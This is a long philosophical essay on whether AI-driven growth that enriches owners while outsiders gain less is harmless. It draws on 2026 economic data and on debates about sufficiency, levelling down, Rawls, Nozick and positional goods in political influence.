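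AI's effects on employment have been modest. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, although AI may be replacing some younger ones. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr thinks the gains could spread widely if competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, or go mainly to the owners of a few winning companies. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, also find small and mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. They expect most of the transition to come later. Goods have not become cheaper overall either. Demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips, and software prices have risen too, enough to add to inflation.

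So far AI has raised wealth more than output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These estimates exclude any productivity gains from AI, which Furman considers "debatable and not large". Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

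The richest 1% of Americans held 51% of stocks and mutual fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, while the bottom half held less than 1% (Peck and Phillips, 2026, *AI wealth effect*). The richest 1% also held 32.5% of all household wealth, a record in Federal Reserve data that start in 1989 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

These figures show who would collect the gains from full automation if ownership stayed as it is and governments did not redistribute those gains. They cannot be used to test predictions about full automation itself, because firms still need human labor.

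### From the total to each person

Growth in total or average income does not show that each person gains, and inferring that it does is the usual mistake. In the running example, average income grows a hundredfold and the outsiders' average income grows tenfold. Suppose there are 99 outsiders who start with equal incomes. Afterwards, nine of them own shares and receive 480 of the outsiders' 500 units, while the other 90 divide the remaining 20. The outsiders as a group are ten times richer, but 90 of the 99 have lost more than half their income.

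Recent American figures show how misleading averages can be. Household stock holdings grew by about $11 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $32,000 per American. If the gains followed the ownership shares that Peck and Phillips report, people in the bottom half received less than about $650 each. Averages can mislead even about the very rich. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%.

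Despite these gaps, some ordinary people seem to have gained from the AI boom. The economist Paul Krugman calls AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs". Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that construction employment has grown since the boom began, especially in the trades that data centers need, and that construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022. Furman finds that spending on most other commercial construction fell 13% in a year, so some of that work may have replaced other building. Meanwhile, Peck and Phillips report that many lower-income households, which own little or no stock, face falling real wages and high inflation.

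## Whether having enough settles what people are owed

Suppose the gains are real and reach every outsider, so that all of them have good homes, excellent medicine and time to enjoy their lives. The owners still have nineteen times as much. According to the second premise of the defenders' case, the outsiders then have no complaint, because having enough is what matters. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*.

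### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt argues that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that economic equality has no moral importance in itself. He calls this the doctrine of sufficiency. If everyone had enough, he writes, "it would be of no moral consequence whether one had more than others". He thinks people who object to inequality are usually troubled because some people have too little, and mistake this for an objection to their having less than others. As evidence, he points out that most of us are not troubled by the gap between the rich and the merely comfortable.

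Frankfurt also thinks that caring about equality is alienating, because people who measure their money against other people's lose sight of what they themselves care about and how much money it would take. In a review of *On Inequality*, the 2015 book in which Frankfurt revised the essay, Weithman traces this charge to the idea that what other people have is external to one's own life, while one's needs and capacities are part of it.

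A traditional argument for equality relies on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra dollar does its owner less good than the one before. If this always happened and everyone benefited equally from the same amount of money, an even split would produce the most well-being. Frankfurt rejects both assumptions. Some people get more out of money than others do, and the last dollar someone saves toward a purchase can be worth more than any of the earlier ones. Equal shares can even be disastrous. If ten people each need five units of something to survive and only forty units exist, all ten die if the units are divided equally, while an unequal division can save eight.

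These examples refute the claim that equality always maximizes well-being, but not the weaker claim that money usually does more for people who have less of it. An economy of 10,000 units is nothing like a shortage in which equal shares kill everyone, and a critic can still argue that another 100 units would do more good for the outsiders than for the owners.

### The thesis that the harmlessness claim needs

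Casal (2007), in *Why sufficiency is not enough*, divides the doctrine into two theses. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further requirements, such as reducing inequality, no longer apply once people are above it.

Nearly everyone accepts the positive thesis. Egalitarians, who value equality itself, can agree that feeding the hungry is especially urgent. So can prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. But the claim that a shrinking share is harmless depends on the negative thesis, which both groups reject. The positive thesis supports ensuring that the outsiders get their 500 units, but it has no bearing on who should have the other 9,500. An assessor therefore can't defend the harmlessness claim by pointing out that nearly everyone agrees people should have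 enough.

The negative thesis can mean that gaps above the threshold do not matter in themselves or, more strongly, that they do not matter even through their effects. Frankfurt defends only the weaker reading, but the claim that a shrinking share of influence is harmless depends on the stronger one.

### What Frankfurt concedes

Frankfurt accepts that the amount of money a person needs may depend on what others have, because money brings power and prestige, and people who care about these have to consider their competitors' resources. He also accepts that economic equality may be valuable for its effects, including those on political influence. He softened his wording over time, writing in *On Inequality* that if everyone had enough money, it would be "of no special or deliberate concern" that some had more. According to Weithman, Frankfurt insists that his arguments have no political implications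 and does not oppose policies that reduce inequality.

*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* criticizes Frankfurt for dismissing worries about inequality when two decades of research had examined its effects. Evidence that inequality damages health or social trust would not refute the view that inequality is unobjectionable in itself, but it would count against anyone who concludes from that view that inequality is harmless.

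The concessions also limit how far Frankfurt's view about money applies to influence. A violinist can work out what lessons and a decent instrument cost without knowing what the neighbors earn, but can't work out how much influence over a tax law is enough without knowing how much other people have. The charge of alienation is also weaker here, because other people's power over you is part of your life in a way that their bank balances are not.

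Frankfurt also treats disrespect as a separate complaint from inequality. People may object to having less because it suggests that whoever is responsible has not treated them with respect. Outsiders whom the owners exclude from every important decision could make this complaint however rich they are.

Weithman objects to Frankfurt's unstated premise that we can find out what people are entitled to by asking what they should care about receiving. People might sensibly think only about their own needs because fair institutions already protect their entitlements. Respect for them as political equals could then entitle them to more than enough, even if they never think about whether they are owed more. Weithman also points out that two people can be equally satisfied after choosing from very unequal options. Someone who is happy tending a garden while others run the world might have chosen differently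 with more resources.

On Weithman's reading, Frankfurt would reply that the relevant respect is for people's particular needs and capacities, not for their equal status. Weithman thinks this sounds more like the care parents owe their children. The comparison matters for the AI case because the owners could care for the outsiders very well and still not treat them as fellow citizens.

### Contentment, compassion and duress

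Frankfurt holds that people have enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that this threshold differs between people because it depends on their aims and circumstances. Someone who is miserable for reasons that money cannot fix may still have enough money. Rich outsiders who are miserable because they have no say in how their society works may likewise have enough money, but it does not follow that they have enough influence.

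Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) bases the threshold on compassion. Crisp imagines an impartial spectator who enters into everyone's situation and gives special weight to the interests of the badly off. In the Beverly Hills case, you can give fine wine either to 10 rich people at welfare level 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people at level 90. Crisp sees no reason to favor the rich just because they are worse off than the super-rich, and concludes that compassion no longer applies once a life is good enough.

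Crisp guesses that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. On this account, political say matters only if it makes people's lives better, so outsiders with long, healthy and pleasant lives would almost certainly be above the threshold, even if AI-driven medicine let the owners live for 800 years. Crisp asks whether a spectator who knew of trillions of beings with far better lives would set the threshold higher, but admits that such questions are hard and relies on intuition. Intuitions about what is enough may be least reliable in a world where some people live ten times as long as others.

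Axelsen and Nielsen argue in *Freedom from Duress* that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in each central area of human life, including health, housing, education, respectful social relations and political freedom. Each area has its own threshold, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

To show why contentment is not enough, Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a country called Squandaria, where many people have poor health or never learn to think critically. Its citizens are as content as those of a better-run country because they have fantastic opportunities to count blades of grass. Axelsen and Nielsen think the better-run country is plainly preferable. Their argument applies equally well to a population that lacks political freedom but is content because it has endless entertainment made by AI.

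What counts as enough also varies by area. A decent home is enough even if others have mansions, but enough political influence may require near equality. If a country gave every aristocrat a second vote and left everyone else with one, the commoners would have as many votes as before, but less influence and an officially inferior status. Axelsen and Nielsen conclude that the commoners would be under duress, and add that the injustice would lie in their having too little, not in the inequality itself.

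None of these writers discusses advanced AI, but their accounts can be applied to outsiders who have abundant goods and good health:

| Outsiders' situation | Frankfurt | Crisp | Axelsen and Nielsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political say, and they do not mind | Enough money | Enough | Not enough |
| No political say, and they resent it | Enough money, if more would not help | Enough, unless resentment ruins their lives | Not enough |
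| An equal say that they choose not to use | Enough money | Enough | Enough |
| Owners could seize everything next year | Unclear, because contentment may not be reasonable | Enough, unless fear or a seizure ruins their lives | Not enough, if the threat is serious |

Only Axelsen and Nielsen treat a lack of political say as a shortfall regardless of how people feel about it. Their account comes close to egalitarianism about political influence, and they admit it may look like an "egalitarian wolf in sufficientarian sheep's clothing". They reply that they accept large gaps in other areas, such as housing. But a sufficientarian cannot use their account to dismiss a large fall in the outsiders' share of influence.

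### Large gaps above the threshold

The Beverly Hills case is about rich and super-rich people. Casal objects that the negative thesis also covers the gap between the super-rich and people who have only just enough. Suppose 400 units is enough for the outsiders and the state needs to raise 90. It could take the money from the outsiders, leaving them with 410, or from the owners, leaving them with 9,410. Everyone has enough either way, so the negative thesis provides no reason to prefer taxing the owners.

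One reply is that people just above the threshold are in more danger of falling below it. Another is that the 90 units would probably do the outsiders more good than the owners. Crisp considers it plausible to maximize total welfare above the threshold, which would make the second reply a reason to tax the owners. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that it matters who has what above the threshold, so a defender of the rising-tide argument who uses them has to accept that the outsiders' further gains still count.

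Axelsen and Nielsen reply that the gap in Casal's case is rarely just a gap in wealth. The super-rich also have more political influence, higher status and better access to health care and education, and these advantages can leave others with too little. If the super-rich could only buy yachts and mansions that others couldn't, Axelsen and Nielsen would not consider the gap unjust. They concede that wealth may be hard to separate from its effects on status and influence. Advanced AI could make this even harder, because the systems that earn their owners' income might also lobby for them and run their security forces.

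In a later introduction to papers on the subject, Axelsen, Nielsen and Vandamme (2017) write that giving no weight to inequalities above the threshold "seemed untenable" after critics responded to the early versions of the doctrine. Casal concludes, as Farrelly (2007) summarizes it in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* offers sufficientarians reasons to add a second threshold, above which people have too much. On such a view, the owners' 9,500 units could be objectionable even if the outsiders had enough.

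### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that anyone can pick out a single level at which a person has enough. It seems strange that someone slightly below the threshold should have a special claim to help while someone slightly above it has none.

Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005), defends the threshold by comparing it to the line between pain and pleasure. Pain is more than a lack of pleasure, and Benbaji thinks a bad life similarly differs in kind from a good one. Being worse off than someone else is therefore not enough to earn priority. In Benbaji's example, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett are both extremely well off, but Buffett much less so, and we seem to have no reason at all to help Buffett first. A prioritarian might say there is a reason but it is too small to notice. Benbaji answers that we do not even feel a need to weigh the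 two men's interests.

Benbaji also considers two people who have had long, happy lives and now need the same treatment. The treatment can give one of them ten more years or each of them five. Splitting the years seems fairer, which suggests that priority still matters among people who are well off. Benbaji replies that anyone who needs life-saving treatment is badly off at that moment, and that extra years of life are not a luxury. By the same reasoning, rich outsiders would be badly off as soon as someone threatened their lives, however good those lives had been.

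The Gates and Buffett example supports the view that luxuries have little moral importance, but both men are also secure and influential, as the people of Beverly Hills presumably are. Someone who doesn't feel that Buffett deserves help first might react differently if Gates could have him arrested. These examples cannot show that gaps in security or political say are unimportant, because nobody in them lacks either.

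In a later article, *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes a weaker version of the doctrine in which priority fades to zero as people approach the threshold. Someone just below it has only a slightly stronger claim than someone just above it. This removes the jump, but sufficientarians still have to say where priority reaches zero.

### Reasons that change but do not disappear

The philosopher Liam Shields keeps the positive thesis but replaces the negative one with the *shift thesis*, which holds that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change. The reasons may become weaker, or start to weaken at a different rate, but they need not vanish. In the AI case, the outsiders' claim to an adequate income might outweigh almost everything else, while other considerations could more easily outweigh their claim to a share of the remaining 9,500 units.

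*Why not More Equality?* calls Shields's position agnostic rather than indifferent about inequalities above the threshold. The position leaves open whether such inequalities matter, whereas the claim that a shrinking share is harmless requires that they don't. Shields still thinks thresholds are important, and in *Reply to Critics* (2017) gives principles of sufficiency an "indispensable and extensive role". One can therefore take sufficiency very seriously without accepting that a shrinking share is harmless.

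In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight also objects to the doctrine's standard form, in which no other distributive goal can outweigh getting people to the threshold. Knight argues that this demands more than justice allows in four respects: the size of the benefits, the number of people who receive them, responsibility and desert, and distribution above the threshold.

Crisp's figures illustrate the first two objections. Suppose the threshold is a welfare level of 25, and you can either raise one person from 22 to 24 or raise a whole group from 26 to 100. Crisp's principle favors the one person however large the group is. Crisp accepts this because he thinks helping the worst-off person is special. Knight's third objection would apply if the one person had knowingly thrown away an ample income. Knight suggests that sufficientarians should balance sufficiency against other considerations.

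Absolute priority would also be very expensive. Widerquist's *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* distinguishes people who fall below the threshold because they lack income from those who fall below it because of health or safety problems. Money can end the first kind of shortfall, but rare diseases and accidents will keep causing the second. If preventing the second kind always came first, society would spend everything it could on harder and harder cases, leaving no one anything to consume above the minimum.

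Defenders of the rising-tide argument who appeal to sufficiency therefore face a dilemma. If they keep absolute priority, the owners may have to give up most of their 9,500 units as long as any outsider is seriously ill or unsafe, far more than the very small tax Mowshowitz expects. If they balance sufficiency against other goals, as Knight proposes, those goals may include equality and political say, and having enough would then no longer settle what people are owed.

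### Setting a threshold for income alone

An assessor who asks only how much money is enough can miss that people lack security or political say. Suppose the 99 outsiders divide their 500 units equally, so that each has about 5, and the assessor decides that 2 are enough. The assessor concludes that the outsiders have no complaint, even though their money comes from payments that the owners can stop at any time. The owners also command the police, and the parliament that the outsiders elect cannot tax the owners.

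An assessor who does ask can still go wrong by averaging the answers. If the outsiders score 10 out of 10 for income, 2 for security and 1 for political say, their average is about 4.3. With a pass mark of 4, they would pass overall despite falling far short on security and political say. Axelsen and Nielsen would not count this as having enough, because they think extra income cannot make up for a lack of political freedom.

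An assessor would be safer setting a separate threshold for each area before looking at the results. For security, they could ask whether the outsiders would still live decently if the payments stopped, and whether a court could enforce their claims against an owner. For political say, they could ask whether the outsiders could block a law that the owners wanted. An assessor who agrees with Crisp may decide that political say needs no threshold of its own, but should then defend the assumption that it matters only when it makes people's lives better.

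## Better off compared with what

The rising-tide argument requires only that everyone gains, not that anyone has enough, so it covers people far below any threshold as well as people far above it. Its name comes from the saying that a rising tide lifts all boats, which was already old in New England when President Kennedy used it in 1963.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. In the running example, the outsiders as a group go from 50 units to 500, and the owners go from 50 to 9,500. This is a Pareto improvement only if no individual outsider loses, so it isn't one if 90 of the 99 outsiders end up with less than before.

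Passing the test does not make a change just. An arrangement is efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Rawls (1999) points out in *A Theory of Justice* that very different arrangements can all be efficient. If two people divide a sum of money, every division is efficient, even one that gives everything to one of them, because neither can gain unless the other loses. Serfdom is efficient if every reform that would help the serfs would make the landowners worse off. In the running example, a split of 500 and 9,500 is a Pareto improvement on 50 each, and so is a split of 5,000 each. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

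### Levelling down

Defenders of the rising-tide argument can still ask what is wrong with the owners' extra wealth if it leaves the outsiders no worse off. Parfit (1995) gives an argument that supports them in *Equality or Priority?*. Suppose that, measured by well-being rather than money, Ana is at 100 and Ben is at 200. A storm then brings Ben down to 100, and Ana gains nothing.

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes things better in at least one way, however it happens.
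2. The storm removes the inequality between Ana and Ben.
3. The storm therefore makes things better in one way, although it hurts Ben and does nothing for Ana.
4. But there is nothing good about the storm.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. He thinks it has great force but is not decisive. Egalitarians cannot answer it by saying that the storm is bad on balance, because the fourth step is that the storm is not good in any way. Parfit (2012) later adds that we should reject a moral theory that includes implausible claims about what can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right.

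A defender of the rising-tide argument can reverse this reasoning. If burning 9,000 of the owners' units would do no good, then gaining them did no harm. But this holds only if the owners' wealth doesn't affect the outsiders. Parfit sets such effects aside, though he notes that being worse off than others may put you in their power.

The objection is also not an argument against sharing. Parfit compares the prioritarian concern for the worse off to breathing at high altitude. People on a mountain struggle for breath because of how high they are, and would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. Prioritarians can agree that burning the owners' wealth would be pointless and still want to give much of it to the outsiders.

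Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion described as absurd in Parfit's argument. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he holds that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only half are, because it is fairer. He does not think anyone should blind the sighted, since equality is only one of the things that matter. He thinks much of the objection's force comes from a premise he calls the Slogan: nothing can be worse in any way unless it is worse in some way for someone.

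Temkin offers two main counterexamples to the Slogan. In one, a generation can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Waiting would produce different children, with better lives. The children born under the wasteful policy would otherwise never have existed, so the policy is not worse for them, and their parents do better under it. Most people still think it is the worse policy. In the other, mass murderers fare better than saints in the afterlife. Temkin thinks this is bad even if it is bad for no one.

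The economist and philosopher John Broome replies that it is bad for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints may never find out, and that it would be unjust for murderers to enjoy a saint's reward even if there were no saints. Someone who doubts that people deserve to suffer will not accept either answer. The example of the two generations does not depend on desert, but a defender of the Slogan could make an exception for choices that determine who will exist.

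Temkin's counterexamples make it unsafe to assume that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. They do not refute the levelling-down objection, which Parfit thinks is stronger than the Slogan and does not depend on it. Many people will still see nothing good in the storm. Even if Temkin is right, he has shown at most that the gap makes the world worse, not that the owners have wronged the outsiders.

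Parfit describes another kind of egalitarian, who objects to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing. This view avoids the levelling-down objection because it does not imply that the storm did any good. To apply it to the outsiders, we have to ask how the division came about and what else they could have had.

### Four baselines

Whether the outsiders are better off with 500 units depends on the baseline. The table compares four baselines, assuming that without AI the economy would have grown by 2% a year and the outsiders would have kept half of it. The figure for the bargain is only an illustration.

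| Baseline | Outsiders' amount | With 500 units, they are |
|---|---|---|
| Their past income | 50 | 450 better off |
| A world without AI, after 35 years | 100 | 400 better off |
| A bargain made while the owners still needed them | 2,000 | 1,500 worse off |
| An even division of the same economy | 5,000 | 4,500 worse off |

Past income is the easiest baseline to measure, but it credits AI with growth that would have happened anyway. Comparing with a world without AI corrects for this, though the result depends on the date of the comparison. With 2% annual growth and no AI, the outsiders' income would have reached 500 units in about 116 years. If their income with AI had stayed at 500 all that time, the gain from AI would have disappeared by then. Barnett's comparison between fast and slow AI development is also of this kind, since a delay means some years without the technology.

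The even division assumes that sharing would not shrink the economy. It might, if the owners had less reason to invest. But the outsiders would still get more than 500 units from an even split as long as the economy stayed above 1,000.

The bargain is the hardest baseline to estimate. Before AI could replace them, the outsiders could have threatened to strike or to vote for a ban. Suppose they could have stopped the change completely, leaving each side with 50. Any deal that gave each side more than 50 would have been worth accepting, so the outsiders could have ended up with anything between 50 and 9,950. If they could only have delayed the change, they would have had to settle for less. This baseline is weak as a standard of fairness because people who never had any leverage, such as those too ill to work, would be owed almost nothing.

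An assessor would be wrong to call people "better off" because they gained against one baseline without saying which baseline it was. It would also be wrong to conclude that AI made them poorer because they have less than an even split would have given them. Past income and the world without AI are the right comparisons for judging whether AI improved the outsiders' lives. Judging whether they got a fair share requires a theory of what they were entitled to, and Rawls and Robert Nozick disagree about that.

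### Rawls and the difference principle

Rawls begins with an imaginary arrangement in which everyone has the same rights, income and wealth, and asks what could justify departing from it. His difference principle allows some people better prospects than others only if this improves the prospects of the worst off. A gain for the worst off is not enough if a different arrangement would give them more.

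Suppose a society with advanced AI can choose among three arrangements, and that heavier taxes discourage investment:

| Arrangement | Outsiders | Owners | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Heavy tax on the owners | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Light tax on the owners | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

All three are Pareto improvements on 50 each, so the rising-tide argument gives no reason to object to any of them. The difference principle favors the heavy tax and rules out the light tax, even though the light tax would make the outsiders ten times richer. When discussing Rawls, Parfit uses a sense of "harm" in which inequality *harms* the worst-off group if the group could have been better off without it. The light tax harms the outsiders in that sense.

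However, the principle does not require preserving the outsiders' share. Under the heavy tax their share falls from 50% to 25%, and Rawls would not object to that fall in itself, though he would object if they also lost political rights. His theory puts equal basic liberties, including the right to vote and hold office, ahead of the difference principle, and except in extenuating circumstances people may not trade those liberties for income. If the outsiders lost the vote under the heavy tax, the 2,000 units would not make up for it.

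The principle also concerns the worst-off group, not the average outsider. If 90 of the 99 outsiders were poor, their prospects would determine whether the principle was satisfied. Rawls applies it to the basic institutions of a society, so it is unclear what outsiders in other countries could claim.

Parfit thinks that absolute priority to the worst off is too extreme if one cares only about how well off people are, not how they compare with others. Suppose a still heavier tax would give the outsiders one more unit, for a total of 2,001, but take 3,000 from the owners, leaving them with 3,000. The difference principle requires this tax, though it is hard to see why such a small benefit should outweigh such a large loss.

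Parfit finds an answer in the philosopher Brian Barry's work. Nobody deserves the luck of being born talented, so equality is the natural starting point. We then allow departures from equality only if they are not worse for the worst off, who in effect have a veto. This explains why even a small loss to the worst off counts for so much, but only to someone who accepts equality as the starting point. The owners may answer that the new wealth belongs to the people who produced it.

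### Nozick and the Lockean proviso

That answer is close to the view Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). John Locke had held that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, if they leave "enough and as good" for others. In Nozick's version of this proviso, taking something unowned does not create a permanent property right if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use the thing, unless the taker compensates them. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert therefore may not charge whatever they like. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on their own terms, because this leaves no one with less than they would have had if the drug had not been invented.

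Nozick recognizes that the proviso needs a baseline. He asks "no worse off than they would be how?" but leaves the details to further work. Interpreters disagree about whether he meant a comparison with a world in which nobody owned anything or with one in which this one thing had stayed unowned. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* defends the first reading, partly because Nozick expects free markets hardly ever to violate the proviso. On the second reading, almost no taking of scarce resources would satisfy it. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses its own version of the proviso and concludes that no one has ever legitimately appropriated any natural resources.

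If the baseline is a world without property, the outsiders have no complaint about their 500 units. They would still have none even if their income fell from 50 to 40, as long as a world without property would have left them with less and nobody had taken what was already theirs. Nozick also does not count losses from competition, so workers undercut by AI could not appeal to the proviso. His theory is therefore more permissive than the rising-tide argument, which requires that everyone gain.

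It does impose some limits. If a few owners controlled all the land or energy that people needed to live, they would be like the person with the water hole. Nozick also suggests that a patent should last only about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the same invention independently. If a rival company would have built the same AI system a year later, this reasoning supports about a year of exclusive rights.

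Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, argues that the proviso is far too weak. In a version of his example with numbers added, A and B each get 10 bushels of wheat a year from land that nobody owns. A then takes all the land and hires B to work it for 11 bushels. Better organization raises the harvest to 30, so A keeps 19. B has gained a bushel, so the proviso is satisfied. But B might have organized the work just as well, taken the land first, and kept the 19. Perhaps B held back out of consideration for A. Cohen sees no reason why B should have to accept "first come, first served". B may even be a better organizer, so both might have had more if B had taken the land. B also now works under A's orders, which a count of bushels leaves out.

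*The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* quotes one reply from the philosopher David Schmidtz, who argues that people who arrive later gain far more from the original appropriation than the first owners did. Americans today live decades longer than the settlers at Jamestown and have things the settlers could not have imagined. This is good evidence that latecomers do better than they would in a world without property. But Cohen's objection is compatible with this, because he is asking why A should have 19 bushels and B only 11.

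Nozick's better reply is that anyone who thinks a group jointly owns some land must explain how the group got that right. Cohen answers that Nozick himself assumes, without defending it, that the land was there for anyone to take. Neither can easily prove the other wrong. In the AI case, much depends on whether the outsiders had a prior claim to some of what the owners use, such as land, minerals and energy.

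### Gaining without having agreed

Cohen's disagreement with Nozick is partly about whether making someone better off removes the need for their consent. Suppose you and I jointly own a house. Cohen points out that I may not wall off a third of it for myself against your will, even if the part I leave you is worth more than your share of the whole was before. You might also have good reason to refuse, since you could then bargain for a larger part of the gain.

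People can be better off without having consented, since being better off depends on how their lives go and consenting is something they do. The benevolent dictator's subjects gain from a regime that some of them may have opposed. People can also consent and lose, as when someone freely makes a bad investment.

The timing of consent also matters. Once A has taken the land, B accepts the job because the alternative is to starve. B's acceptance shows that B prefers the wage to starvation, but it doesn't show that B agreed to let A have the land. Outsiders who sign up for payments after their labor has lost its value are in a similar position, and an assessor should not treat their signatures as consent to the change that made them dependent.

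Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because a single person could then deny all the others their 500 units. Cohen admits that it may be hard to say how joint owners should decide. A majority vote is one possibility, but it binds the people who lose. Many changes do not need consent. A new bakery does not have to ask the one across the street for permission, even if it takes half of the older bakery's customers. A critic who says that nobody asked the outsiders therefore has to identify a decision they had a right to take part in. Fencing off common land or weakening their votes would qualify, but finding a cheaper way to do accounts probably would not.

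## Whether influence can be judged apart from what others have

The right to take part in a decision is worth little to people whom others can always outvote or outspend. If prices hold steady, outsiders who go from 50 units to 500 can buy ten times as much bread, however much the owners have. But they may not gain ten times as much influence over a tax law, because the owners now have 9,500 units to spend arguing for the opposite law.

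### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from the book: scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, at least in the short or medium term, without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include old master paintings, scenic land and leadership jobs. As a country grows richer, builders can put up more houses but cannot add coastline, so the plots by the sea still go to the people with the highest incomes. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, quotes Hirsch's summary: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." People may even lose by competing, since they work harder just to keep their places.

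Most philosophers instead define positional goods as goods whose value depends on what others have, as Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift proposed in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). Both definitions apply to influence. A seat in a cabinet of twenty is positional in Hirsch's sense, because adding seats makes each one matter less. Money for lobbying is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense, because it buys less when opponents have more of it, even though its supply can grow without limit. Tyssedal points out that people often use goods of the second kind to compete for goods of the first.

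### A reason to limit gaps without valuing equality

Brighouse and Swift use their definition to argue that even people who see nothing good in equality have a reason to limit some gaps:

1. The value of some goods to their holders depends on how much of them other people have.
2. When the people at the top get more of such a good, the holdings below lose value, even though nobody has taken anything.
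3. Reducing the top holdings therefore makes the lower ones more valuable, even if nobody receives what the people at the top lose.
4. Prioritarians and sufficientarians care about how well off the people at the bottom are in absolute terms.
5. They therefore have a reason to limit gaps in these goods.

Suppose an outsider and an owner are on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and each spends 2 units on lawyers. If the owner's spending rises to 40, the outsider has the same lawyer as before but a much worse chance of winning. Cutting the owner's spending back to 2 would help the outsider even if the court destroyed the other 38 units. The levelling-down objection, that taking resources from the better-off without giving them to anyone else benefits no one, therefore does not apply.

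The argument gives a reason but does not settle the question. An abstract of an earlier draft, which Brighouse posted as Harry (2004) in *More on Positional Goods*, notes that unequal shares can leave people worse off in one good but better off all things considered. For example, the outsider may lose the lawsuit and still prefer the world in which the owner's company cured a disease.

Tyssedal rejects the third step as a general claim. Suppose ten people compete for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the gap between third and fourth place doesn't change who gets the jobs. Making everyone's education equal would not create a fourth job, and employers would have to choose in some other way, which might not favor the people who lost out before.

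This is right about contests decided only by rank. The philosopher Tammy Harel Ben Shahar, whose work Drissen describes, distinguishes those contests from ones in which the size of the gap matters. In a housing market, for example, what your money can buy depends on how much more other people can spend. Brighouse and Swift's argument works much better for the second kind, so its force in politics depends on how money affects the results of political contests.

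### Growth, and ties to rank that can be loosened

Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues that many supposedly positional goods are not positional, because growth can make them more valuable to people who still rank lower. In one of his examples, Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a post at a research institute. Donna cures cancer there and uses the resulting funds to hire Mary for a better job than the one they competed for. Mary still has less education than Donna, but her education is now worth more to her. Freiman makes a similar point about self-respect, arguing that rich societies support more clubs, sports and subcultures, so more people can find something they do well.

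Freiman does not extend this to political power, which he treats as a standard example of a positional good because its total is fixed. Printing twice as many ballots gives nobody more power. Creating new offices doesn't add power either, since theirs comes from existing offices or, if they govern something previously unregulated, from citizens. He adds in a note that political power may not be purely positional. His objection is therefore a good reason to expect the outsiders to gain jobs, medicine and perhaps self-respect from the owners' wealth, but not political power.

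Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, explains why growth helps in some cases and not in others. The value of a *position-sensitive* good depends on rank only because of how a society happens to work. Education, for example, gives an advantage in the job market because employers prefer candidates with more of it. People who rank lower can gain from growth, which creates more good jobs, or from rules that make rank matter less, such as a requirement that employers consider only the qualifications a job requires.

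A *position-defined* good consists in holding a certain rank. Coming first in a race is one example, because if every runner got a gold medal, the medal would no longer mark the winner. Cass argues that civic status, a person's rank as a citizen, is another. Growth cannot give the lower citizens of a two-class society more of it, because they object to being ranked lower. Sufficientarians and prioritarians therefore have the same reason as egalitarians to want civic status to be equal, and for Cass, having enough of it means having equal status.

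This status also depends on why people receive what they have. Cass does not think members of a group are equal citizens if others regard them as inferior and give them an equal set of goods out of pity. Outsiders would likewise lack equal standing if the owners gave them equal incomes as a favor.

### Four kinds of political influence

Political influence includes several things that depend on rank to different degrees:

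| Kind of influence | Does growth help people who rank lower? | Can rules make rank matter less? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | No | Only by making votes equal |
| Lobbying | Only if their budget grows faster than their opponents' | Yes, with spending caps or public funding |
| Agenda-setting | Very little, since a parliament can debate only so many bills | Partly, with reserved time or lotteries |
| Control over one's own life | Yes | Yes, with rights that others cannot outvote |

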